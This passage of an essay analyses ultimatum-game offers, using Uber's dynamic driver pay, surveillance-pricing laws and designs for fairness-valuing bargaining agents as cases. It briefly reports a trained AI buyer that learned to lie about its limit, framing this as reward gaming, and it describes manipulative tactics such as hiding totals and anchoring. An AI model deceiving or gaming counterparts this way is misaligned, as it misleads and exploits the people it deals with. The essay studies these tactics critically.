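Croson's experiment partly separates fear of refusal from the motive to be fair, because responders can't judge the division. The dictator game separates them further, because responders can't refuse at all. In both cases, people offer less on average but still give a considerable amount. A purely selfish proposer would give nothing as a dictator, even if it had predicted refusals perfectly in every earlier game and all its offers had looked fair.

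A defender could narrow the second premise to cases where responders can refuse without losing much, responders know what is being divided, and the proposer can't tell what each responder's threshold is. The argument is much stronger there. The ordinary human motive to be fair isn't a very reliable alternative, after all. In the $10 game, 21% of the dictators gave nothing, as did more than half of those in Bolton and colleagues' version. A selfish proposer may well treat responders who reject low offers better than a mildly fair-minded proposer treats people who can't refuse.

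But the narrower argument depends on those conditions continuing to hold. Fair offers made under them don't show what an agent would do if the conditions changed, and a selfish agent may be able to profit by changing them itself.

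## Gaming the responder

When an offer is too low, a proposer can raise it to the responder's threshold or lower the threshold to the offer. Suppose a responder refuses anything below $4 out of $10, and the proposer wants to offer $3. The proposer can add a dollar and keep $6, or convince the responder that $3 is the usual amount and keep $7.

The second approach, gaming the responder, raises the chance of acceptance by changing what the responder knows, expects or has as alternatives, without improving the offer. A proposer that cares only about its own payoff will choose whichever approach leaves it with more.

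### Acceptance as a measure of fair treatment

Many people refuse offers they consider unfair, so a high acceptance rate is some evidence that a proposer treats people fairly. But an agent rewarded for low offers that people accept earns 1 − x from each acceptance, whether the responder accepted because the offer was good or because the agent misled them.

Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, so that a selfish proposer facing strangers offers half and everyone accepts. The proposer then finds a tactic that lowers every threshold by 0.1 (people whose threshold was already below 0.1 now accept anything). The best offer is now 0.4, which everyone accepts. The proposer's income rises from 0.5 to 0.6 of the sum, and the responders' falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Nobody refuses in either case, so the refusal rate alone would not reveal the change. A selfish proposer would pay up to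 a tenth of the sum per responder to use this tactic.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded for improving it. The agent doesn't need to plan the behavior, because training by trial and error reinforces whatever came before a high reward. This is probably how Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to claim falsely that it had reached its limit.

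Some ways of lowering a responder's threshold are harmless. If an employer truthfully explains that a contract pays the firm very little, an applicant who had assumed otherwise might accept a lower wage because they now know more. A reasonable test of whether a tactic is harmless is whether the responder would still accept if they knew what the proposer knows about the deal and the proposer had done nothing to worsen the responder's alternatives.

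### Hidden totals, anchors and habits

Hiding the total can let a proposer offer less, because many people judge an offer by its share of the total. Suppose a driver insists on a third of what they think the passenger paid. If the driver knows the passenger paid £60, the driver's minimum is £20. If the driver guesses £36 instead, the minimum is £12. Proposers in Croson's experiment made lower offers when responders didn't know the total, so people seem to understand this advantage without training.

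The tactic works best if the proposer hides every total. If it hid only the large ones, responders could infer that a hidden total was large. Responders who can see the total insist on more when it is larger, so the proposer has to share some of any increase. Hiding every total keeps their minimum the same whatever the sum, so the proposer can keep the whole increase.

Anchoring means presenting a worse offer first so that the real one looks better. It carries little risk when the two sides can keep talking, and language models trained to bargain learned to open aggressively. A true ultimatum game ends when the responder refuses the first offer, but the proposer can still mention worse offers it might have made. Students in Falk and Fischbacher's study judged a low offer far less harshly when all the alternatives were worse. A proposer that controls the list of options, or can lie about it,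 could therefore make a low offer seem kinder by adding options it never meant to use.

Getting people used to lower offers takes longer and requires repeated dealings. A proposer may do it by accident, but one that plans ahead could do it on purpose by making offers it expects people to refuse. Suppose a responder will accept no less than 30%, but after refusing a single offer of 10% will accept 25% from then on. The proposer gives up the 70% it could have kept in that round and gains 5 points in every later round, so it breaks even after 14 later rounds. This is the reverse of strategic refusal, because the proposer gives up money now to change what the responder will accept later.

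A company that deals with the same people every day would soon get through fourteen rounds. But the proposer needs the effect to last, and experienced responders in laboratory games became stricter toward low offers, so the tactic could easily backfire.

### People with poor alternatives

The lowest offer a responder will accept also depends on what happens after a refusal. People who would lose a lot by refusing will accept less, and a proposer that can identify them can send them its lowest offers.

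Suppose a driver has just dropped off a passenger two hours from home. The drive back uses £12 of fuel, and the driver values two hours of work at £30, so for an ordinary trip of that length the driver would want at least £42. But this driver will spend the fuel and time getting home anyway, so a driver who cares only about money would take a passenger home for £5.

A low offer doesn't prove that the proposer is exploiting this driver's position. The trip costs the driver less, and hauliers in a competitive freight market often accept low rates for return loads for the same reason. If several companies are bidding for the driver, the pay might be low but still well above £5. Exploitation is more likely if one company sets the price and knows the driver is stuck.

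A proposer can also worsen a responder's alternatives to accepting. It could recruit more responders than it needs, so that anyone who refuses waits longer for another offer, or it could send fewer offers to people who refuse. Either would lower people's thresholds for accepting without changing the offer, and the drop in refusals might then be mistaken for satisfaction.

### How Uber changed drivers' pay

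Ride-hailing pay is a useful real case because the company repeatedly makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to drivers and holds a great deal of data about them. In Britain, Uber originally set fares by distance and time and took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country within months. Uber now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The app doesn't show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

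*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to Uber drivers' pay. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group for gig workers, which used data protection law to obtain drivers' records from the company. The records covered 258 UK drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

The researchers calculated hourly pay in two ways, both before costs such as fuel and insurance and adjusted for inflation. One counts all the time drivers are logged in and available, including while they wait for a job, which an employment tribunal had ruled is working time. The other follows Uber in counting only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger.

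| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time on a job | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their available time on jobs before dynamic pricing and 53% after it. Roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay therefore comes from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay on jobs. An algorithm that lowered each offer toward the least a driver would accept would mainly reduce pay on jobs. Longer waits fit better with another complaint from the drivers who helped design the study, that Uber had recruited too many people. But recruiting too many people could also lower the pay that drivers will accept, since Binns and colleagues argue that drivers become reluctant to turn down poorly paid trips when they fear that somebody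 else will take them.

Of 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this £1.45 drop as larger than the one among all drivers, although that one was £3.14. Perhaps the researchers did not adjust the smaller group's figures for inflation.

The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the decline, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. The drivers were also volunteers who had asked a campaign group to retrieve their data, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers.

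### The dispute over Uber's share

The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) reported that Uber's commission had risen from around 25% to 29%. Uber replied in the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* that it did not recognize the study's figures. It said its share, averaged over a week, had "remained stable for several years" but could vary between weeks and drivers.

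Both sides are partly right. The 29% is Uber's median share, while its mean share stayed at 25%, according to Binns and colleagues, who say this supports the company's claim. The median and mean now differ because the share varies so much between trips. On some trips Uber keeps more than half the fare, and on others it pays the driver more than the passenger paid.

Neither average shows what share of total fares Uber keeps. Suppose five passengers pay £6, £10, £14, £20 and £30, and Uber keeps −5%, 20%, 29%, 36% and 45% of these fares. The mean percentage is 25% and the median is 29%, but Uber keeps about £26 of the £80, or 33%. These numbers are invented, but the researchers did find that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips. Drivers also earned less per minute on the trips where Uber took the largest cuts.

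The researchers also estimated how much Uber kept, before its own running costs, for each hour a driver spent on trips. This amount rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The researchers don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation. British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the middles of the two periods, so if the figures are unadjusted, the real increase was closer to 15%.

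Uber's weekly averages aren't directly comparable with the study's, because the company subtracts passenger discounts and fees paid to third parties from its share. In a reply quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said that its UK drivers took home over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, more than in the same period of 2024. This is consistent with the study, since total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours.

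Larger cuts on expensive trips are what we would expect from a proposer whose responders can't see the total. Under the fixed commission, charging a passenger £10 more gave the driver another £7.50. Now a driver who doesn't know about the extra £10 has no reason to ask for part of it. Since late 2024 Uber has shown drivers its average share each week, but not its share of any particular trip. One driver in the study asked a passenger and learned that the passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

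### Does Uber target each driver's limit?

The study's data do not show an algorithm targeting individual drivers' acceptance limits. Uber could take a larger cut of expensive trips just by charging some passengers more while paying every driver the same for the same trip.

Some of the study's results are also weak evidence against targeting. An algorithm that exploited lenient drivers would pay less to those who accept nearly every job, but the drivers whose pay held up had somewhat higher acceptance rates than the others. But the difference was small, and accepting more jobs reduces waiting, which raises hourly pay and could hide a penalty for leniency.

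Binns and colleagues also trained models to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, but models trained and tested on trips from the same year explained 86% of the variation in pay in both 2022 and 2023, and 89% in 2024. If Uber had started adjusting pay heavily to the individual driver, the details of the trip should have explained less than before. This test could still miss a small adjustment, because trip length accounts for most of the variation, and paying some drivers 5% less would hardly affect the result.

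The most suggestive evidence from Uber is a remark its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, made to investors in February 2024. He said that Uber could improve its "targeting of different trips to different drivers", using their preferences or behaviour, and that pay had moved from flat rates to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver" (Insider Monkey, *Uber Technologies, Inc. (NYSE:UBER) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*).

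In context, much of Khosrowshahi's remark is about matching drivers with trips they like. He had just explained that some drivers want long trips and others want airport runs or dislike the suburbs. Sending airport trips to drivers who like them could benefit both the drivers and Uber. But he also spoke of offering the right price to the right driver, and a driver who likes airport trips will presumably accept less for one. An algorithm that knows drivers' preferences can use them to find better matches or to pay less for the same match, and it isn't clear from the remark which Uber had in mind.

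In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange led a legal claim against Uber in Amsterdam, covering about 241,000 drivers in the EU and UK. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports the allegation that Uber subjects drivers to solely automated decisions, including profiling, and unlawfully trained its algorithm on their data. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*, drivers say Uber has offered different people different rates for the same job, and pays less for return journeys because it calculates that drivers won't want to drive home empty.

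Uber rejected the allegations, saying that it doesn't adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's history of accepting or refusing trips to personalize offers. This denial is much more specific than Uber's statements about its average share. It is hard to reconcile with Khosrowshahi's phrase "based on the driver", unless he meant something like the driver's location or the practice differs between countries.

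Courts and regulators have criticized Uber's algorithms, but mainly on other grounds. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without adequate notice, and Uber said it would appeal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes an earlier ruling that companies can't cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain an algorithm's decisions. That ruling may help drivers more than the fine, because it could help them find out how Uber calculates their pay.

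Uber introduced a similar system in American cities in 2022. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*, Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch said that such an algorithm could learn the lowest rate a driver will take, but added, "We don't have any evidence that Uber is doing this". His main objection was that secrecy made it impossible to check whether Uber was doing so.

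A proper check would need data on the offers drivers refused as well as the trips they completed. Researchers could then compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip at the same time, and see whether those who had accepted low offers before were offered less. Uber sometimes shows one trip to several drivers at once and gives it to the first who accepts, so this comparison should be possible.

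That feature, called Trip Radar, may affect what drivers accept. Sam Vance, a driver in Ohio, told The Markup that he usually had a second or two to respond before someone else took the trip. In his hurry he once accepted a five-hour round trip to Cleveland for $90, though similar trips had previously paid at least $140. Uber introduced upfront offers partly so that drivers could see the pay and destination before deciding, but that doesn't help a driver who has no time to read them.

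### New rules on individual prices and pay

American lawmakers have moved much faster to regulate individual prices than individual pay. In July 2026, New Jersey banned using personal data to set different prices for groceries, and the ban takes effect in August 2027. Mondaq's *New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act Prohibits Surveillance Pricing For Groceries* (2026) notes that Maryland and Connecticut had already passed bans covering groceries and other consumer goods. Since November 2025, New York State has required most businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

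In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed enforcement policy for sellers who use personal data to set prices based on what they believe a customer is willing to pay. Such pricing is very close to predicting the price at which each person will refuse. The commission proposed to act against unfair or deceptive uses, not to ban the practice entirely.

New York City went further in November, when the council voted 44 to 5 to stop businesses from using personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the law still allows discounts for groups that customers say they belong to, such as veterans or teachers, but not for groups that a business infers they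 belong to. Customers can also ask what personal data a business considered in setting a price.

None of these laws covers wages. Colorado came closest to regulating both prices and wages, with a vetoed bill that would have barred companies from using surveillance data to set either for individuals. Mondaq's *Colorado Pioneers First-in-Nation Ban On "Surveillance Pricing" And Algorithmic Wage Setting* describes an exception for data about the task itself, if the employer clearly told workers about it in advance. Klamann, in *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes 'surveillance pricing' bill prioritized by legislative Democrats*, reports that the bill would have stopped Uber and Lyft from using personal data to pay drivers differently.

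Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill in June 2026. According to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing* (2026), he thought it was too broad and could expose acceptable discounts to legal action. He also pointed to another new law, which he said would give consumers and workers more transparency when an automated tool leads to an unfair price or wage. His objection was mostly about discounts for shoppers, and it is a much weaker argument against the part of the ban that covers wages.

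California enacted four laws on workplace AI in September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Four New California Laws Reshape the Rules for Workplace AI* (2026), they cover discipline, dismissal, surveillance and layoffs. So an employer can't dismiss someone solely on an algorithm's advice, but apparently may still let an algorithm set their pay.

In the EU, the Platform Work Directive gives platform workers rights to information, consultation and human oversight of automated decisions. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* points out that other workers lack these protections. It also argues that privacy law isn't enough, because a system can comply with it and still put excessive pressure on people.

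That criticism also applies to the American bans. A rule against using personal data stops a company from estimating each person's threshold, but the company can still lower everyone's without such data by hiding the total from all its workers, showing them all the same misleading anchor, or recruiting more people than it has work for. Disclosure rules address the hidden total more directly. Binns and colleagues mention a Colorado law that requires ride-hailing platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip.

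### Can an accepted offer wrong the person who accepts it?

One driver in the study had complained to Uber about how little of the fare drivers received. By the driver's account, the company answered, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". We can turn this answer into an argument that would defend any low offer:

1. The responder accepted the offer.
2. Accepting left both sides better off than having no deal.
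3. A deal that both sides accept and gain from wrongs neither of them.

If all three are true, a proposer can't wrong anyone by offering as little as they will take.

Gaming weakens the first premise. A driver who accepts £32 without knowing that the passenger paid £64 has agreed to the £32, but not to an equal split with Uber. Someone who accepts because of a lie about the proposer's limits has consented in an even weaker sense. Still, this objection applies to only some low offers, because the driver heading home with an empty car may fully understand the situation and accept anyway.

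The second premise depends on what we compare the deal with. Suppose a driver could normally earn £12 an hour elsewhere on the platform, but the company recruits so many other drivers that this falls to £6. It then offers the driver £7 an hour. Accepting leaves the driver £1 an hour better off than refusing, but £5 worse off than before the recruitment. If a proposer may worsen people's alternatives before the benefit is measured, it can make almost any offer look beneficial.

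Philosophers who write about exploitation have mostly attacked the third premise. For example, a traveller might miss the last bus from a village and have to be at work early the next morning. The only person with a car offers a ride for $500, when the usual price is $50. The traveller knows all this, would rather pay than lose the job, and accepts. Both are better off, yet many people would say the car owner took unfair advantage of the traveller.

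Alan Wertheimer called this mutually advantageous exploitation in *Exploitation* (1996). He defined exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and he judged fairness by comparing the price with the one that informed, unpressured people would reach in a competitive market. The $500 ride fails this test, and a driver's pay might too if the platform hides the fare or uses the driver's need to get home.

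Wertheimer's test is less helpful when the market itself produces low pay. If there are far more drivers than passengers need, even well-informed drivers competing freely would earn little, and their pay would pass the test. Anyone who thinks a market wage can be unfair will consider this too lenient. The test also can't be applied to the ultimatum game, which has no market price.

The most serious defence of the third premise is Wertheimer's nonworseness claim. The car owner would have wronged nobody by staying in bed. On this view, offering the ride for $500 can't be morally worse than that, because it is better for the traveller. Matt Zwolinski uses this reasoning in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008) to defend sellers who raise prices after a disaster. He argues that they do more for the victims than people who sell them nothing, whom nobody blames. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*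 entry on exploitation, written by Wertheimer and later revised by Zwolinski, also discusses the claim.

But someone who is free to make no offer can still wrong a person by making an unfair one. An employer doesn't have to hire anybody, but if the employer hires two people for the same work and pays one of them less because of her race, the employer wrongs her, even if she prefers the job to unemployment. We don't normally think the employer can excuse the unequal pay by pointing out that the job might not have existed.

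The nonworseness claim also fits an established platform poorly. The business can't run without drivers, so its managers are choosing how to pay them, not whether to deal with them at all. Showing that drivers gain from a gamed offer compared with no offer does little to justify the gamed offer when the company could easily have made an honest one.

So the argument fails as a general defence of low offers, but a low offer isn't necessarily wrong. An offer can be low because there is little to divide, or because the work takes the responder almost no time or effort. Even if an offer is exploitative, a ban might leave the people it exploits worse off. Zwolinski stresses this point about price gouging, and it also applies to offers that vary from person to person.

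### When individual offers reach more people

Tailoring offers to each person sometimes helps strict responders without hurting anyone else. When most people accept 10% of the sum and a small minority insist on half, a selfish proposer that has to make everyone the same offer chooses 10%, and the strict people refuse it and get nothing. If the proposer can recognize them, it offers them half, and the others still get 10%.

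Now suppose that 50 people are lenient and 50 are strict. The best uniform offer is half, which everyone accepts. If the proposer can tell people apart, it cuts the lenient group's offer to 10% and makes no additional deals. The defence of individual offers therefore works only if somebody would refuse the best uniform offer. The same algorithm can help people in one market and hurt them in another.

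Prices provide the more convincing examples. Suppose six out of ten customers would pay $10 for a medicine that costs almost nothing to make, and the other four can afford only $4. A seller that must set one price earns more by charging $10 and losing the poorer customers. If it can charge those customers $4, they get the medicine and nobody pays more. Cases like this make a broad ban on individual prices look harmful. Iman Jodeh, one of the Colorado bill's sponsors, had the opposite case in mind, in which a company charges a parent more for diapers or medication because its data show that the parent urgently needs them.

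Individual prices may favour poor people at least some of the time, because customers with little money often can't pay a high price, which gives sellers a reason to charge them less. But poor workers often can't afford to turn down a job, so employers have a reason to pay them less, and individual wages will usually favour people who can afford to refuse. It is therefore rather odd that most of the new laws cover prices and leave out pay.

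Uber defends dynamic pricing by saying that it can pay more for less attractive trips. This is plausible, and the trips on which it pays the driver more than the passenger's fare may be examples. But a company can base higher pay on features of the trip, such as a remote pickup, without knowing how badly a particular driver needs the money, so this benefit doesn't support tailoring pay to the person.

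A company might agree to pay some people more than a published rate and nobody less. This would protect lenient people only if somebody else set the rate, such as a legislature or a union. In the example with 50 lenient people, a company that chose its own rate would publish 10% and offer half to the strict ones, as it would have done without the agreement. The rate also has to cover the right hours. Uber pays its British drivers only for the time they spend on a job, so longer waits can reduce what they earn in a day even if their pay for each job never falls below the minimum.

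## Agents built to value a fair division

Laws and unions can limit a selfish agent from outside. A designer can also change the agent itself by rewarding it for fair outcomes, forbidding offers below a fixed share, or keeping its offers close to those that people make. All of these agents can still use predictions of refusal, but the designs differ in how much the agent can lower an offer when it predicts that refusal is unlikely.

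### A fairness term in the reward

In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) used the Fehr–Schmidt formula as the reward for a learning agent that divided 100 units. They set α, the weight on being behind, at 0.6 and tried two values of β, the weight on being ahead.

The agent kept a bell curve over the amounts it might claim, starting with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. In each round it compared the mean with a random draw from the curve, and moved the mean as follows, where s is the standard deviation:

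new mean = old mean + 0.05 × (score of draw − score of mean)/s × (draw − old mean)/s

Suppose the draw is 55, which leaves the responder 45. With β = 0.3 the score is 55 − 3, or 52. That is more than the 50 from an equal split, so the mean rises by 0.02. With β = 0.7 the score is 55 − 7, or 48, and the mean falls by 0.02. The table shows the average results of 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each.

| β | Can the responder refuse? | Proposer keeps | Responder gets |
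|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.3 | No | 100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 72.3 | 27.7 |

The responder would accept no less than 27.3, so the agent with β = 0.3 offered almost exactly that. A purely selfish agent would have learned to make the same offer. De Jong and colleagues call this a "human" way to play, but people usually offer about 40%.

The larger weight, β = 0.7, protects the responder in all three situations where a selfish proposer causes problems. The agent gives half even when the responder can't refuse. Misjudging the threshold hardly matters, because almost everyone accepts half. If the responder's α fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold would drop to 14%, and an agent with β = 0.3 would lower its offer to match. The agent with β = 0.7 would still offer half.

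Some language models may already have a large β. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated it at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it at 0.54 for Google's Gemma. But the same paper gives Gemma an α of 0.45, which implies that it would refuse offers below 24%, and also reports that Gemma accepts any positive offer. Such estimates roughly summarize past choices and don't guarantee fair offers in a new situation.

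Lu and colleagues also tried to train preferences into GPT-4o. They wrote 400 worked examples for a selfish agent and 400 for a moral one, all based on a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The moral agent gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player acted as it did. They then tested both agents in ultimatum games. The proposer chose between an equal and an unequal split of 100 points, and a refusal left each player with 10.

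Both agents always proposed the equal split. The selfish agent's forecasts could explain its choice. It predicted that responders would accept a split of 85 to 15 only 31% of the time, so proposing that split would earn 33 points on average, compared with 50 for the equal split. But 81% of people accepted the 85 to 15 split in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, so an agent with accurate forecasts would have expected about 71 points from it and had a selfish reason to propose it.

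The moral agent is more puzzling. Lu and colleagues say that a proposer with purely moral preferences of this kind would offer an unequal split and accept any offer, but their agent never offered an unequal split and accepted 15 points only 2% of the time. The intended preferences evidently didn't carry over from the examples in one game to the other game.

### A seller that aims for equal gains

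In a price negotiation, the agent usually doesn't know what the deal is worth to the other side, so it may have to estimate a fair price. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built an agent to play the seller in a classroom exercise about a used car. The seller can't go below $12,500 and the buyer can't go above $13,500, and neither knows the other's limit. At a price of $13,000, each gains $500.

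The seller aims for the deal that makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. Its reward is the smaller gain if it gets at least an equal share, and minus the smaller gain if it gets less. Ignoring a small adjustment for the value of walking away, a price of $13,200 gives a reward of 300, and $12,800 gives −300. The reward is therefore highest at an equal split, and lower when the seller falls short than when the buyer falls short by the same amount. Oddly, a price of $12,990 gives −490 while $12,500 gives 0, so the seller scores worse by falling just short of an equal share than by giving the buyer the entire gain.

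To choose a price, the system prompts GPT-3.5 for five plausible offers, which helps exclude prices no person would name. A neural network trained through self-play estimates the reward from each offer, and a tree search looks ahead through possible replies. GPT-3.5 then puts the chosen offer into words.

The system starts by estimating the buyer's limit from a market range that goes up to $15,000, and lowers the estimate as the two sides bargain. If the estimate is too high, the seller asks for more than an equal share even though it aims to be fair. It eventually drops to $12,600 if the buyer keeps refusing, so a buyer who knew this could wait and take nearly all the gains. Simulated buyers that insisted on up to 80% of the estimated gains did not exploit this, but they followed a fixed rule and weren't looking for the seller's weaknesses.

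In the human trial, 30 people each bargained with this seller and with GPT-4. The gains below follow from the average prices.

| | GPT-4 | Fairness-driven seller |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $12,702 | $13,032 |
| Seller's average gain | $202 | $532 |
| Buyer's average gain | $798 | $468 |
| Average gap between the two gains | $610 | $300 |
| Rating as a negotiator (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.10 |
| Rating for human-likeness (out of 5) | 3.97 | 3.93 |

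Shea and Yu mark only the difference in the gap as statistically significant. They report no deal rate, and they excluded conversations in which buyers walked away from a price that would have earned them money, calling this irrational or a misunderstanding. The ultimatum game is known for this kind of refusal. All of these refusals came from the GPT-4 condition, so people may have walked away from the fairness-driven seller less often, but Shea and Yu don't say how many refusals they excluded. They also excluded conversations in which their own system's price-handling components failed, or in which GPT-4 sold below its limit.

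The fairness goal made this seller tougher. GPT-4 gave most of the gains to the buyers, some of whom complained that it was too easy to bargain with. The trial therefore didn't test whether the same goal would restrain an agent that takes too much, such as Liu and colleagues' trained buyer.

Dividing gains equally also only partly protects people whose alternatives get worse. If the buyer became desperate and would pay up to $14,500, the equal-gain price would rise from $13,000 to $13,500. A selfish seller who knew the buyer's limit would raise its price by $1,000, the full increase in that limit. If the buyer couldn't refuse, there would be no limit from which to measure the buyer's gain, so the designer would need another standard, such as the usual market price.

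### A fixed floor on offers

A floor restricts the agent's choices without changing its goal. The agent still maximizes (1 − x)F(x), but only over offers of at least some share m. If the best selfish offer is below m, the agent will usually offer exactly m. It does the same when the responder can't refuse or when people become willing to accept smaller offers.

A floor also limits the damage from a bad forecast, and sometimes benefits the proposer too. The overconfident proposer in the earlier example offered 39%, which 27% of people refused. A floor of 45% would reduce refusals to 16%. The responder's average payoff would rise from 28% to 38% of the sum, and the proposer's from 44% to 46%.

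But the agent remains selfish about everything the floor doesn't cover, such as how long drivers wait for work. A floor can also prevent deals that both sides want. If the proposer could earn 65% of the sum elsewhere, it would do better to make no offer than to meet a 40% floor, even if the other side would gladly take 30%.

The closest built system seems to be a neutral adviser that recommends terms to both sides. Singh (2026) argues in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* that rewards alone can't reliably make an agent fair, so the system corrects its recommendations as it generates them. It starts with random values for how much each side gains and refines them in many small steps. At each step, it adjusts them toward meeting three conditions: each side does better than it would without a deal, each gets at least a proportional share, and the gap between them is at most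 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On one artificial dataset and two sets of recorded human negotiations, at least 99.7% of recommendations left both sides better off than with no deal. The average shortfall from a proportional share was at most 0.009. The combined benefit was at most 3% lower than under a standard bargaining solution. The system recommends only levels of benefit, so someone still has to find a division of the goods that provides them. Singh acknowledges that this step can break the conditions, though it rarely did so in tests where having no deal was worth nothing to either side. No live negotiators had to accept or refuse the recommendations.

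### Staying close to human play

People often give more than a selfish agent would, and even dictators give about 28% on average. A designer can use this by penalizing the agent for departing from what people do. In a common version, the agent makes each offer x with a probability proportional to

h(x) × e^(p(x)/L),

where h(x) is how often people make that offer, p(x) is its expected payoff, and L sets how closely the agent follows people.

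Suppose people offer 50% in eight cases out of ten and 20% in the other two, and half of responders refuse the lower offer. The agent then offers 50% about 82% of the time when L = 1, and 92% of the time when L = 0.1. If everyone starts accepting 20%, these figures fall to 75% and 17%. The same happens if responders lose the right to refuse and the agent keeps using the old records of people's offers. The agent never makes an offer that no person has made, however profitable it predicts the offer would be, so a wrong forecast can only affect which of the human offers it chooses.

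De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, anchored their agents more loosely by dropping the fairness formula and having them learn by playing against simulated people with fixed strategies. In a small test, one simulated person offered 4.5 units out of 10 but accepted as little as 1. Two learning agents soon offered 1, because they had adapted to what the simulated person would accept and ignored its more generous offers.

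In the main experiments, the fixed players offered 4.5 and refused anything less. Without fixed players, the learning agents' offers fell to 0.01. When 30% of the 200 players were fixed, the average strategy of the whole population was 2.64. It rose to 4.45 when players could also drop partners who offered too little. The fixed players, which simulated people, influenced the learning agents by refusing their offers and avoiding them as partners, so these agents would have had no reason to offer anything to someone who couldn't refuse.

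An agent that directly copies people's offers avoids this problem, but people's offers and standards may change. In *The Social Ultimatum Game*, Chang, Levinboim and Maheswaran simulated six players who at first refused anything below 5 out of 10. Each player's threshold then moved toward the offers that player received. If a threshold moves 30% of the way, a single offer of 1 lowers it from 5 to 3.8. Adding one player who made such offers could make the whole group's fair standards much less stable. An agent that keeps updating its records of human play could learn from people whose expectations other agents have already lowered. Never updating the records would prevent this, but the agent would also miss any improvement in people's standards.

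An agent that copies people may also match them only on average. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that people and language models can achieve similar total gains even though people make strategic concessions and the models accept most offers.

### How the offers compare

The next table shows these designs applied to one responder. Each proposer estimates the responder's limit at 30%, with a standard error of 5 points. The last column covers the case where the true limit is 45%.

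| Proposer | Offer | Offer if the estimate falls to 20% | Offer if refusal is impossible | Accepted if the limit is 45%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 39% | 29% | 0% | No |
| β = 0.25 | 40% | 31% | 0% | No |
| β above 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Selfish with a 40% floor | 40% | 40% | 40% | No |
| Copy of the average person | 42% | 42% until the records change | 28% | No |

The mild fairness term adds only one or two points to the selfish offer, so an agent can value fairness and still behave almost exactly like one that doesn't.

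### Whose idea of fairness?

All these designs require somebody to choose a standard of fairness, and people disagree about what is fair. Even researchers measure fairness in price negotiations in different ways. Shea and Yu start from the midpoint between the two sides' limits, while *AgreeMate* (2024), a project that trained language models to haggle, uses the midpoint between the prices they hope for. If the car seller hopes for $14,500 and the buyer for $12,500, *AgreeMate*'s midpoint is $13,500, which gives the buyer nothing by Shea and Yu's measure. Under *AgreeMate*'s measure, a side also gains by starting with a more ambitious hope.

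Disagreement about what is fair is a good reason for designers to state their standard openly and ask the people it affects, but not for leaving fairness out. A selfish agent also applies a standard, giving less to people who demand less, and few people would defend that as fair. Designers don't need complete agreement to rule out the worst offers. People who disagree about whether a responder deserves 35% or 50% may still agree that 5% is too little.

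### When profit outweighs fairness

An agent built to value a fair division can still make an unfair offer if the extra profit outweighs the value it places on fairness. Suppose a designer gives an agent a bonus worth $2 for offering half, and responders accept 30%. When the sum to be divided is $10, lowering the offer from 50% to 30% earns the agent an extra $2, which the bonus just offsets. When the sum is $1,000, the lower offer earns an extra $200, so the bonus is too small to prevent it.

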